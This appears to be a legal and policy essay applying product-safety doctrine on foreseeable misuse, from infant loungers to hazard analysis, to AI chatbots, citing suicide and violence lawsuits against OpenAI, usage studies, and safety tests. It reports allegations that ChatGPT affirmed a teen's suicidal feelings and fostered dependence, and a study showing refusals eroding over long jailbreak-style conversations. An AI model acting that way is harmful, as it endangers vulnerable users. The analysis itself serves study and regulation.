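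The agency's experts had compared the Podster with a flat crib mattress and had proposed no safer lounger. Young cited section 2(b) of the Restatement and suggested that the lack of a safer alternative might be enough to defeat the case. In the bed-sharing death, photographs showed at least three other infant sleep or lounging products in the home, and he asked whether the parents would have used one of those without the Podster. He distinguished the magnet case on the same ground, since strong magnets cause a particular injury because of what they are, while a baby can suffocate on many soft things.

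He also relied on the lounger's safety record. In a little over twelve years, caregivers had probably put babies on Podsters tens of millions of times, and the agency knew of three deaths. If parents misused the lounger as often as one expert believed, and babies got into danger on it as easily as another said, there should have been many more deaths.

This is a good argument against the experts' strongest claims. It is weaker as proof that the lounger was safe enough, since a rare danger can still be serious when the harm is a baby's death. Three deaths among 180,000 Podsters is one for every 60,000 sold, while the eight deaths in the Boppy lounger's recall notice come to about one for every 400,000. The comparison is limited evidence, because the Podster count is small and Young doubted that the lounger had caused any of the deaths. Still, it suggests that the Podster's record was no better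 than that of a product the CPSC had already recalled. The agency's lawyers mentioned the Boppy recall but gave the judge no evidence about it.

The agency's staff appealed to the Commission. In CPSC's *Order Vacating Initial Decision, Dismissing Complaint and Returning Case to Adjudication* (2026), the commissioners reached "no conclusions about the merits". They reasoned that the new standard for infant cushions already barred Leachco from making loungers that did not comply, and that nobody knew how many old Podsters were still in use. They also vacated Young's decision so that it would not count as precedent.

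The agency rarely sues for a recall and, according to Arnold & Porter, even more rarely drops such a suit. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented Leachco, says the evidence "clearly pointed to caregiver misuse", not to any defect. The final order doesn't endorse that view, and it leaves open what the agency must prove when misuse is foreseeable but the product is no more dangerous than others like it.

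### What makes misuse foreseeable

Misuse can be foreseeable even when it is foolish or deliberate. In Southland Mower v. CPSC (1980), a manufacturer argued that people who removed the safety shield from a lawnmower had chosen to take the risk. A federal appeals court held that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could still regulate foreseeable misuse, and saw no evidence that these people understood how badly a blade could injure them. Behaviour is easiest to predict when it is normal for the people concerned, such as toddlers putting things in their mouths or tired parents not wanting to wake a baby.

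Past incidents are the most direct evidence of foreseeable misuse, but a regulator does not have to wait for them. In 1991 the CPSC ruled that one brand of electrified rods, used to drive worms out of the ground, was defective. It knew of no deaths from that brand, but similar rods had electrocuted more than two dozen people. Injuries from another company's product therefore count if the same feature caused them. The agency failed to establish that link in the Podster case.

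A maker must expect a wider range of misuse when vulnerable people use its product. Article 6 of the European Union regulation requires assessors to consider the risk to children, older people and people with disabilities. Cases involving children also raise the question of how much care to expect from adults. Metry thought poor supervision had contributed to a toddler's death from swallowed magnets. The CPSC set that finding aside as irrelevant, because a child can swallow a magnet in seconds and no reasonable amount of supervision would reliably prevent it. Young, by contrast, faulted the agency for leaving caregivers' responsibility out of its case.

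A product's appearance can also lead people to misuse it. Article 6 specifically covers products that look like food, or that appeal to children though not meant for them. The magnets did both because they resembled the silver candies used on cakes. Marketing can have a similar effect. Zen advertised its magnets as refrigerator art, and the CPSC reasoned that parents would not expect something displayed on a refrigerator to be deadly.

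A warning helps only if the person at risk, or someone looking after them, sees it and is likely to follow it. The magnets' warnings stayed on the packaging when the balls were separated from it. In both cases the agency's experts testified that no warning would work. The CPSC concluded that the design itself was the problem, whereas Young held that the lack of better warnings could not count against Leachco if they would have been useless. The CPSC's reasoning fits the Third Restatement better, because a maker that can't prevent a danger with warnings has more reason to look for a safer design.

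Under comment m to section 2 of the Third Restatement, however, sellers need not guard against "every conceivable mode of use and abuse". In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a student climbs the back of a wooden chair to reach a high bookshelf and falls when the top bar snaps. The maker is not liable, because the misuse is too unreasonable to design against. Standing on the seat of a chair is different, because people do it all the time.

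Foreseeable misuse doesn't always make a product unlawful. Under the American rule, a product such as a kitchen knife has no defect if its usefulness outweighs the risk and both come from the same feature. Under Article 6(2) in EU law, a product is not dangerous merely because a safer one exists or because its maker could have made it safer. An American claimant under section 2(b) usually has to prove that a safer design was available, while a European authority has to show instead that the risk is unacceptable.

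### The hindsight objection

Manufacturers complain that almost any misuse looks foreseeable once it has hurt someone. Retail & Consumer Products Law (2018), a legal blog for consumer goods companies, said that lawsuits and enforcement over foreseeable "and unforeseeable" misuse had become the norm. It asked how far companies should go to prevent such injuries, and at what cost.

Psychological experiments support the complaint. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect on judgments of negligence in 1995. Most people who had to decide in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding thought a flood too unlikely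 to justify it, but most of those who were told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Warning them about hindsight made little difference.

Foreseeability is best judged by what people knew before the injury. The CPSC had conducted more than a dozen recalls of toys with loose magnets since 2006, and Zen began selling in 2009. Leachco's warnings against sleep show that it had thought of the danger. A warning doesn't prove that the misuse was common or the design defective, but it makes it hard for a company to claim that the misuse was unforeseeable.

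Whether it is fair to use hindsight also depends on the purpose of the decision. A recall is meant to prevent the next injury, so a regulator should use everything it has learned, including from accidents that nobody predicted. A company can therefore lose the right to keep selling a product even if it was not at fault when it designed it. The objection to hindsight is much stronger when a court awards damages, or when an agency fines a company for failing to report a danger soon enough, because those decisions judge what the company did with the information it had at the time. EU law requires a risk analysis before sale. If the analysis records which misuses the company considered and why it thought some too unlikely to design against, a court can assess those reasons as they stood before anyone was hurt.

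## Which uses of an assistant are foreseeable

### OpenAI's misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. In its answer, filed on 25 November and quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company blamed the harm at least partly on his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". OpenAI cited its terms of use, which bar people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar everyone from asking it for advice about self-harm. Under those terms, users also agree not to rely on its output as their only source of factual information.

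OpenAI also disputes causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family quoted selected portions of his chats, which needed more context.

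The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. In a statement quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, he said that OpenAI had twice changed its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. In their complaint, the parents call the death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. Fortune (2025), citing the lawsuit, reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Raine's messages as self-harm content.

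The case is now one of the 33 coordinated California suits. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that when there were only 12, a judge put them on hold until they had a trial judge. They are now before Judge Ethan Schulman. The San Francisco Focal described the central legal question as whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and OpenAI says it is a service. The misuse defence is still only an argument in the pleadings.

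OpenAI makes a related argument about the shooting at Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people and wounded six in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, said that OpenAI "knew this would happen", PBS reported. A company spokesman responded that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and had not encouraged illegal activity. OpenAI argued in court that it could not have known about the gunman's plan and had no legal obligation to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But according to the complaint, quoted by CyberScoop, the gunman's questions taken together gave reason for concern that he had a plan, possibly against his own university.

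### What a ban in the terms of use proves

OpenAI's answer in Raine conflates what the company allowed ("unauthorised" and "unintended" use) with what it could predict ("unforeseeable" use). The ban on seeking self-harm advice is good evidence that OpenAI did not authorise that use, but it also suggests that OpenAI could foresee the use, since a company has to think of a use before banning it. Leachco had the same problem with its warnings against letting babies sleep on its loungers.

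This defence is hard to establish in California. Under the state's standard jury instruction on product misuse, the defendant must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm.

OpenAI could fairly say that lawyers write terms of use to cover everything they can imagine, so a ban shows only that a use was conceivable. The ban by itself therefore proves less than the family would like. The safeguards OpenAI built are better evidence. It ran software that scanned users' messages for self-harm and trained ChatGPT to offer crisis resources, which a company is unlikely to do for a use it considers extraordinary.

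The ban is also a poor warning, because someone in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to consult the terms of use and a teenager has probably never read them. The parents allege that their son could subscribe without any age check or parental consent. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents sued.

It is also hard to call these conversations misuse at all. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support. That design is sensible, because a person who gets a flat refusal may stop talking. But it makes confiding suicidal thoughts a use that OpenAI designed ChatGPT for. Only asking for help to act on those thoughts would then be misuse, and a user can move from confiding to asking within a single conversation.

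### What people use assistants for

The largest public study of ordinary use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and other economists, including OpenAI staff. They used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025, and no person read the messages. By the end of that period, about 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Roughly 5.7% concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care, and 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection.

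ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day, so the 1.9% about people's relationships and feelings came to nearly 50 million a day. When OpenAI launched a dedicated health feature in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week. OpenAI can hardly call such questions an unintended use, because it has built a feature to attract them.

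Anthropic found a similar pattern for Claude. In June 2025 it published an automated analysis of about 4.5 million conversations, of which 2.9% involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship. Companionship and role-play, including romantic role-play, together made up less than 0.5%.

Both companies measured their own products with their own classifiers, which outsiders cannot check. Sorting by topic also hides conversations that change course, such as Raine's, which started with homework, according to Fortune. We can learn little about children from either analysis, because Chatterji and colleagues left out users who gave their age as under 18, and Anthropic requires its users to be adults.

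The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and their parents in autumn 2025. Of the teenagers, 64% used chatbots, 59% used ChatGPT, and 12% had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice. Only about half of the parents said that their child used chatbots. Pew did not ask about consent under OpenAI's terms, but parents who don't know that their child uses a chatbot are unlikely to have agreed to it.

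Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Network Open*) similarly found that 13% of the 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 they surveyed had used chatbots for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. More than nine in ten of those users found the advice at least somewhat helpful, which is little evidence of its quality but suggests they will ask again.

### The arithmetic of scale

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly active users show signs of a mental health crisis in their conversations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The table converts OpenAI's estimates into numbers of people and adds a hypothetical behaviour that one user in a million shows.

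| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of users | At 800 million users | At one billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Invented one-in-a-million behaviour | 0.0001% | 800 | 1,000 |

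OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect because they are rare, and that its estimates might change as its methods improved. One person can also appear in more than one row. Even if the suicide estimate were ten times too high, the actual number would still be 120,000 people a week.

A provider could have predicted from public health statistics, before it had any conversations to examine, that suicidal people would use its chatbot. In the US government's household survey for 2023, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the previous year, and any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them. Their use of ChatGPT therefore does not show that it makes people suicidal.

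The invented row raises the harder problem of scale. If one user in a million shows a behaviour in a given week, a provider with a billion weekly users will see it about 1,000 times a week. Almost anything a person might do with an assistant is foreseeable in that sense, so a test based on it would exclude almost nothing.

Courts have not usually treated a misuse as foreseeable just because someone, among many users, will eventually do it. With enough chairs in enough homes, somebody will certainly climb the back of one to reach a shelf, yet the chair maker in the Restatement's example is not liable for the fall. Liability there depends on how reasonable it is to expect the behaviour from a user and to design against it. For an assistant, the useful questions are therefore how common the use is, how bad the harm would be, and what a safeguard would cost.

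Scale affects the cost of preventing misuse. A chair maker pays for a stronger top bar on every chair, whereas an AI provider can develop a safeguard once and apply it to a billion users. It is therefore reasonable to expect providers to deal with rarer misuse than a furniture company would. However, a safeguard that wrongly blocks even a small share of harmless requests will do so repeatedly, which offsets some of the saving.

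Predicting what a particular person will do is different from predicting how people in general will use an assistant. Suppose a detector catches 99% of users who are planning some rare crime and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If one user in a million has such a plan, then among a billion users the detector flags 990 of the 1,000 planners and about ten million innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 10,000 is planning the crime.

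Joshi and OpenAI can therefore both be right. OpenAI could know that someone would eventually discuss a mass shooting with ChatGPT and still not know from a single question that this user would carry one out.

Repeated flags raise the odds that a user is guilty. With the same detector, each flag would multiply those odds by 99 if the flags were independent, so three flags would take a user from one in a million to roughly even. In practice flags are seldom independent, since a novelist writing a thriller might set off the detector every day. Still, the Florida complaint's claim that the questions mattered cumulatively rests on this reasoning. That reasoning is stronger in Raine, where the 377 messages came from one user and, according to Tyson & Mendes, OpenAI's system had rated some of them as showing acute distress with more than 90% confidence.

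### From ordinary reliance to planned crime

The range starts with people who use an assistant for what it appears to be good at and believe what it tells them. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. If these accounts are true, neither user misused the product. OpenAI's best defense here is the clause about not relying on output as a sole source, but to follow it, people would have to distrust a product whose main attraction is that it answers their questions.

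Vulnerable people often use assistants in the same way as everyone else, but are less able to protect themselves. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it. Children are an even clearer case, because product safety law already expects makers to consider them. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple are suing Google over their 13-year-old daughter's use of Gemini on a school-issued laptop. Google would struggle to call a child's use of a school laptop unauthorised, whatever a court makes of the couple's other allegations.

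Emotional dependence develops gradually, and the user may never choose it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used an automated classifier on about 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week. They found severe signs of emotional attachment in roughly one in 1,200 conversations, and of reliance or dependency in one in 2,500. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had earlier followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

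The provider's design may contribute to dependence. Raine's parents say ChatGPT fostered his by remembering personal details, acting human and habitually affirming what he felt. If they are right, calling his reliance misuse is a bit like blaming a child for swallowing magnets made to look like sweets.

Some users deliberately try to defeat an assistant's safeguards by wording a request so that it gives an answer it would normally refuse. This is called jailbreaking, and it is so predictable that providers hire testers to attempt it and have paid outsiders who succeed. A court has held that a regulator may act on the foreseeable removal of a lawnmower's safety shield, which is much the same behaviour.

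The effort needed to evade a safeguard should matter more than whether the user intended to evade it. If a distressed teenager can get past a safeguard by rephrasing a question, it offers little protection. A skilled attacker who spends days getting past it is closer to someone who climbs the back of a chair, a misuse the manufacturer need not design against. Raine's parents deny that he jailbroke the chatbot.

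Planned crime is among the hardest uses to foresee. The user wants to hurt somebody but may hide it, and often asks questions that would be innocent from anyone else. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates did not cover planned violence, so they don't show how common it is.

Misuse remains nearly as predictable along this range. Providers know that some users will try to jailbreak their assistants, just as they know that others will ask about a rash. But the user's own responsibility for the harm increases. Safeguards also place a greater burden on everyone else, because it is easier to add a caution to medical advice than to identify one murderer among thousands of people curious about guns.

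### Where the provider's duty should stop

A traditional answer is that the duty stops at another person's free decision. Tyson & Mendes expect OpenAI to argue that suicide is an independent choice that breaks the chain of causation, and that it had no duty to protect a user from himself without a special relationship, such as that between doctor and patient. This argument is weaker against a design claim than against a claim that the company should have rescued someone, because a maker who must plan for foreseeable misuse must plan for other people's decisions. It is weaker still if the user was 16, or if the assistant encouraged the decision, as the Raines allege.

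OpenAI's argument about public information is stronger. Libraries and search engines provide facts that a few people will use to do harm, and a duty to withhold every such fact would make assistants useless to students, nurses and crime writers. But the argument applies only to isolated facts, not to an assistant that adapts its answers to one person's situation over many conversations or approves of what the person is planning.

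Safeguards can also harm the people they are meant to protect. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* reports researchers' warnings that directly challenging a delusion may make a vulnerable user withdraw further. Refusing to discuss suicide at all would turn away more than a million people a week, some of whom may have told nobody else about their suicidal thoughts. A duty to design for suicidal users must therefore require more than refusal.

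The opposing argument is that providers can see how their product is being used. Boppy could not know when a parent had put a baby down to sleep on its lounger, but an assistant's provider processes every message and can respond while the dangerous use is still going on. It is reasonable to expect more of such a company, but only if it can tell which users are in danger, and the ten million false flags show how hard that can be. Sending all of the wrongly flagged users' conversations to the police would itself do serious harm, and it would teach users to hide their intentions.

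One workable approach is to separate safeguards for all users from interventions with a particular user. Predictable kinds of use, including suicidal crises and simple evasion, justify safeguards for everyone, since the provider can build them without identifying anybody. A duty to suspend an account or warn a third party should require specific evidence about the user. Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976) offers a model. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A provider is not a therapist, and a Florida court does not have to follow California, but the requirement of a specific danger would also suit chatbot providers.

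In a San Francisco stalking case, a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, saying that her ex-boyfriend, recently released from a mental health facility, would resume using ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI therefore had a named user and a named target, and no longer had to find one dangerous person among hundreds of millions. The company said it had suspended his account the day before she sued, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer, who also represents the Raines, said it had refused to act for months. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

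How the law should treat a warning that comes only from the provider's own software is less clear. Possibly no employee saw the 377 messages that OpenAI's system flagged in Raine. If an automatic flag counts as knowledge, a provider might reduce its legal risk by turning off detection. But liability for negligence also depends on what a reasonable company would have found out. If OpenAI turned off its detectors, for example, it would have to explain why it did so after publishing figures showing that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning.

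## Hazard analysis for an assistant

If the European Commission is right that chatbots are products, a provider must analyse an assistant's risks before offering it to people in the EU. In the United States, no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, according to *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for such a law.

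The five steps of ISO/IEC Guide 51 apply to an assistant as they did to an infant lounger, and ISO 12100, an international standard for machine designers, describes them in more detail. ISO 12100 covers only products with moving parts, so an assistant falls outside it, but the steps work just as well for products without moving parts. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the standard's new edition, adds AI that changes its own behaviour to the causes of malfunction that designers must consider. A newer draft was open for comment until September 2026, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026).

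The example is an invented 15-year-old girl who is unhappy at school and talks to a general-purpose assistant most evenings for several weeks.

### Users and uses

The analyst first works out who will use the product and how. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, a consumer is vulnerable if age, literacy or a physical or mental condition puts them at greater risk, so the girl qualifies on two grounds. The analyst must also consider others the product affects, such as her parents. A minimum age in the terms of use does not remove her from the analysis, because Article 6 of the European Union regulation covers products that children are likely to use even if nobody designed them for children.

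A girl starts by using an assistant for homework, which is an intended use. Then she mentions a falling-out with friends, and after a few weeks she is telling the assistant things she has told nobody else. Many users come to confide in an assistant this way, and an analyst using the ISO draft would have expected it. The draft's examples of foreseeable misuse include behaviour under psychological stress, the behaviour of children, and taking the "path of least resistance", such as typing to an assistant at midnight because it is easier than waking a parent.

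Article 6's point about misleading appearance also applies to an assistant's manner, because people tend to treat a program that talks like a friend as a friend. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes tests of the mode OpenAI turns on for users it believes are 13 to 17. The Institute is part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. When a tester told ChatGPT that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, its answer included "You don't have to stop talking to me." Under OpenAI's own rules, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence.

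The length of use matters too, as it does for a heater left on all night. This girl uses the assistant for several weeks. OpenAI has acknowledged that conversations can start out benign and shift into sensitive territory, in a statement quoted in FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. An analyst who looks only at the assistant's first reply therefore misses most of the use.

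The ISO draft on machine safety excludes illegal misuse from the risk assessment, apart from cyber threats. That is reasonable for a lathe, but the same rule would let an assistant's provider ignore fraud and planned violence. Guide 51 and the EU regulation have no such exclusion.

### Identifying the hazards

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines a hazardous situation as one in which somebody is exposed to a hazard, and a hazardous event as one that can cause harm. For the girl, one hazard is the assistant's tendency to agree with its user. The hazardous situation is that she confides in the assistant while she feels hopeless, and the hazardous event is a reply agreeing that nothing will get better. These distinctions are useful for a product with open-ended outputs because an analyst can name the tendency without listing every sentence it might produce.

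The same conversations contain other hazards. The assistant might miss a hint, help her hide her condition from her parents, or take up time she would have spent with friends. Missed hints are a particular concern because Common Sense Media (2025) found, in tests run with a Stanford laboratory, that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people.

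Article 6 adds a product's learning functions to the things to examine, and for an assistant these include its memory. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, one tester described symptoms of psychosis, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory but also recommended talking to an adult. If the girl did the same, the assistant could start the next evening's conversation with no memory of the most important thing she had said.

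Analysts also look for hazards in records of past accidents. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 reported AI incidents and collected 136 conversations. Of these, 68 are real failures and 68 are corrected versions of them, which researchers can use to test whether a filter can tell good replies from bad. The review produced ten categories of hazard. Misinformation was the most common, with more than a third of the incidents, and another category covers failures to respond properly to vulnerable people.

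The collection is good for checking whether an analyst has forgotten a whole category, but it is a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens. Le Jeune and colleagues included only cases with a published conversation and classified harm from the point of view of the company running the chatbot. Damage to the company's reputation made up almost 90% of the total. If the girl came to harm and her parents kept her chats private, the case would not appear. The ISO draft gives designers a general warning against presuming that a risk is low because they know of few accidents or none.

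### Estimating the risk

An analyst can estimate the risk of an injury by describing it as a chain of events and judging how likely each event is once the earlier ones have happened. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Event | Invented probability, given the events above it |
|---|---|
| Over a year, a teenage user spends several weeks confiding serious distress to the assistant | 1 in 50 |
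| The conversations turn to suicide | 1 in 10 |
| The assistant gives a reply that makes things worse | 1 in 5 |
| No alert, crisis message or other safeguard brings in someone who can help | 1 in 2 |
| The teenager makes a suicide attempt that would not otherwise have happened | 1 in 200 |
| **All five** | **1 in 1,000,000** |

Multiplying the five figures (1/50 × 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/200) gives one in a million, so a provider with ten million teenage users would expect about ten such suicide attempts a year. The estimate counts only attempts that would not otherwise have happened, because some distressed teenagers would attempt suicide without ever having used an assistant.

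Multiplying is correct only if each probability takes the earlier events into account. Suppose the provider tests its parental alerts separately and finds that they miss half of the teenagers in danger. The girl's hints about her feelings may mislead both the model and the software that triggers the alert. If alerts miss nine in ten of the teenagers whom the model has already failed, the overall risk is 1.8 in a million, nearly twice the first estimate. Engineers call it a common cause failure when one cause defeats both safeguards, and it makes the second safeguard less effective than separate testing suggests.

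Small errors also compound. Suppose each of the five figures in the table could be three times too high or too low. If all five were too high, the true risk would be 243 times lower (3⁵). If all five were too low, it would be 162 times higher (3⁴ × 2), because a probability of 1 in 2 can only double before reaching certainty. The true risk could then lie anywhere between about one in 6,200 and one in 243 million. The errors are unlikely to all point the same way, but "one in a million" is still far less exact than it sounds.

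### What testing can establish

A provider can replace some of the invented figures by testing, most obviously the chance of a harmful reply. Suppose it runs *n* independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the provider can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million would require three million clean tests.

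The meaning of a one-in-1,000 rate depends on what counts as a test. In the invented example, 20,000 of the ten million teenagers come to talk about suicide each year. If each test simulated several weeks of conversation, 3,000 tests without a harmful reply would still be compatible with harmful replies to 20 of those teenagers. If each test were a single question, the same result would give much less assurance, because a teenager who received 500 replies, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, would have a 39% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

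Even that calculation assumes that the five-hundredth reply is as safe as the first. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested this assumption on three models that anyone can download, using two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a separate safety classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. They ran 2,500 conversations of the longest length for each pair of model and request.

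| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline continued even while the simulated user's messages were becoming safer, which suggests that the earlier conversation, including the model's own unsafe replies, was influencing its later replies. Later replies in a conversation are therefore not independent tests, and a provider learns much less from 3,000 replies in 60 conversations than from 3,000 separate conversations.

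These percentages do not apply directly to the girl. The models are small, they ran without a provider's filters, and the simulated user was determined to get forbidden information, whereas she is only looking for comfort. No human checked the classifier's labels. But the study shows that a model can score very well on first replies and very badly fifty replies later, and the girl's conversation will run well past fifty replies.

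### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute's test is closer to the girl's situation. The Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT, about half of them before OpenAI launched the teen mode in August 2026 and half afterwards. They included 390 different mental health prompts. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that the responses to 201 of these should include a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical service.

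On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, ChatGPT gave such a resource for 77% of the 201 prompts before the launch and 74% after it, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. The share of replies encouraging the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, while the share naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. That fall, about 20 prompts, is less likely to be chance, but the Institute acknowledged that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen mode may not be the cause.

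ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in these tests, and reviewers judged much of its advice clinically sound. The Institute still rated it an "unacceptable risk" because its referral rate fell below the 95% threshold for three of the five most serious kinds of harm. The referral rate for suicide and self-harm was 88%.

The Institute also tested the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents who have linked their accounts to their child's. Testers posing as four invented teenagers disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, in sessions lasting up to an hour, but no alert arrived. The Institute also sent hundreds of prompts from other accounts over several weeks, which produced four alerts in all.

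OpenAI disputed the method, saying in a statement that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, "making their findings inaccurate" (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). It told the Institute that alerts start working about three hours after a parent and child link their accounts. The Institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, and stood by its interpretation. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, which makes a bias against the company less likely but doesn't settle the dispute.

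OpenAI's objection seriously weakens the experiment with new accounts, but it does not affect the referral rates, which do not depend on linking. It also does not settle what would happen to the girl. Her parents may have linked their account months ago, but her history is mostly homework, while the accounts that produced alerts had weeks of conversations about mental health. If no alert would reach her parents and nothing else brought in help, the "1 in 2" in the table would become a certainty and the overall risk would double.

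### Judging the risk

The analyst next decides whether the risk is tolerable. Many companies use a grid for this. The grid below takes its three severity grades from the ISO draft, but its probability bands and verdicts are invented. Probabilities are per teenage user per year.

| Severity | Below 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, such as a few bad nights' sleep | Low | Low | Medium |
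| Serious, such as an illness needing treatment | Low | Medium | High |
| Death | Medium | **High: the girl's case** | High |

The draft requires designers to consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even if it is improbable. A suicide attempt can be fatal, so the girl's case belongs in the bottom row. At one in a million it falls in the middle column, so the provider has to reduce the risk.

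The probability estimate could be wrong by enough to put the case in any of the three columns. Severity is much less uncertain, and no cell in the bottom row is rated low, so it makes sense to base the decision on severity. ISO (2020), in guidance for makers of medical devices, has a separate clause on risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Under the EU regulation, companies must also take account of the precautionary principle, which the European Commission explains as acting when there is reason to doubt that a product is safe.

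The invented verdicts rest on an unstated value judgment about how much risk is tolerable. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the tolerable level depends on society's values, what is achievable and what it costs, and drafters of standards should review that level when better technology makes a lower risk affordable. Counting an assistant's harmful replies does not settle how many the law should accept.

### Reducing the risk

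ISO/IEC Guide 51 sets a strict order of preference for reducing risk. Designers should first make the product itself safer, then add guards and protective devices if that is not enough, and rely on warnings and instructions last. Safer design comes first because it tends to stay effective, while guards can fail or be removed by users, and people may not follow instructions.

For an assistant, the safest design changes remove something. A provider could stop the assistant from claiming feelings, switch off romantic role-play for minors, or end very long conversations. These changes would make the girl less likely to become dependent on the assistant. Training the model to respond well to distress also counts as design, because it changes the product itself. But training lacks the permanence that puts design first in Guide 51, while removing a feature comes closer to it. The models in Salmani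 and Lewis's study had been through instruction training, and their good behaviour still wore off under pressure.

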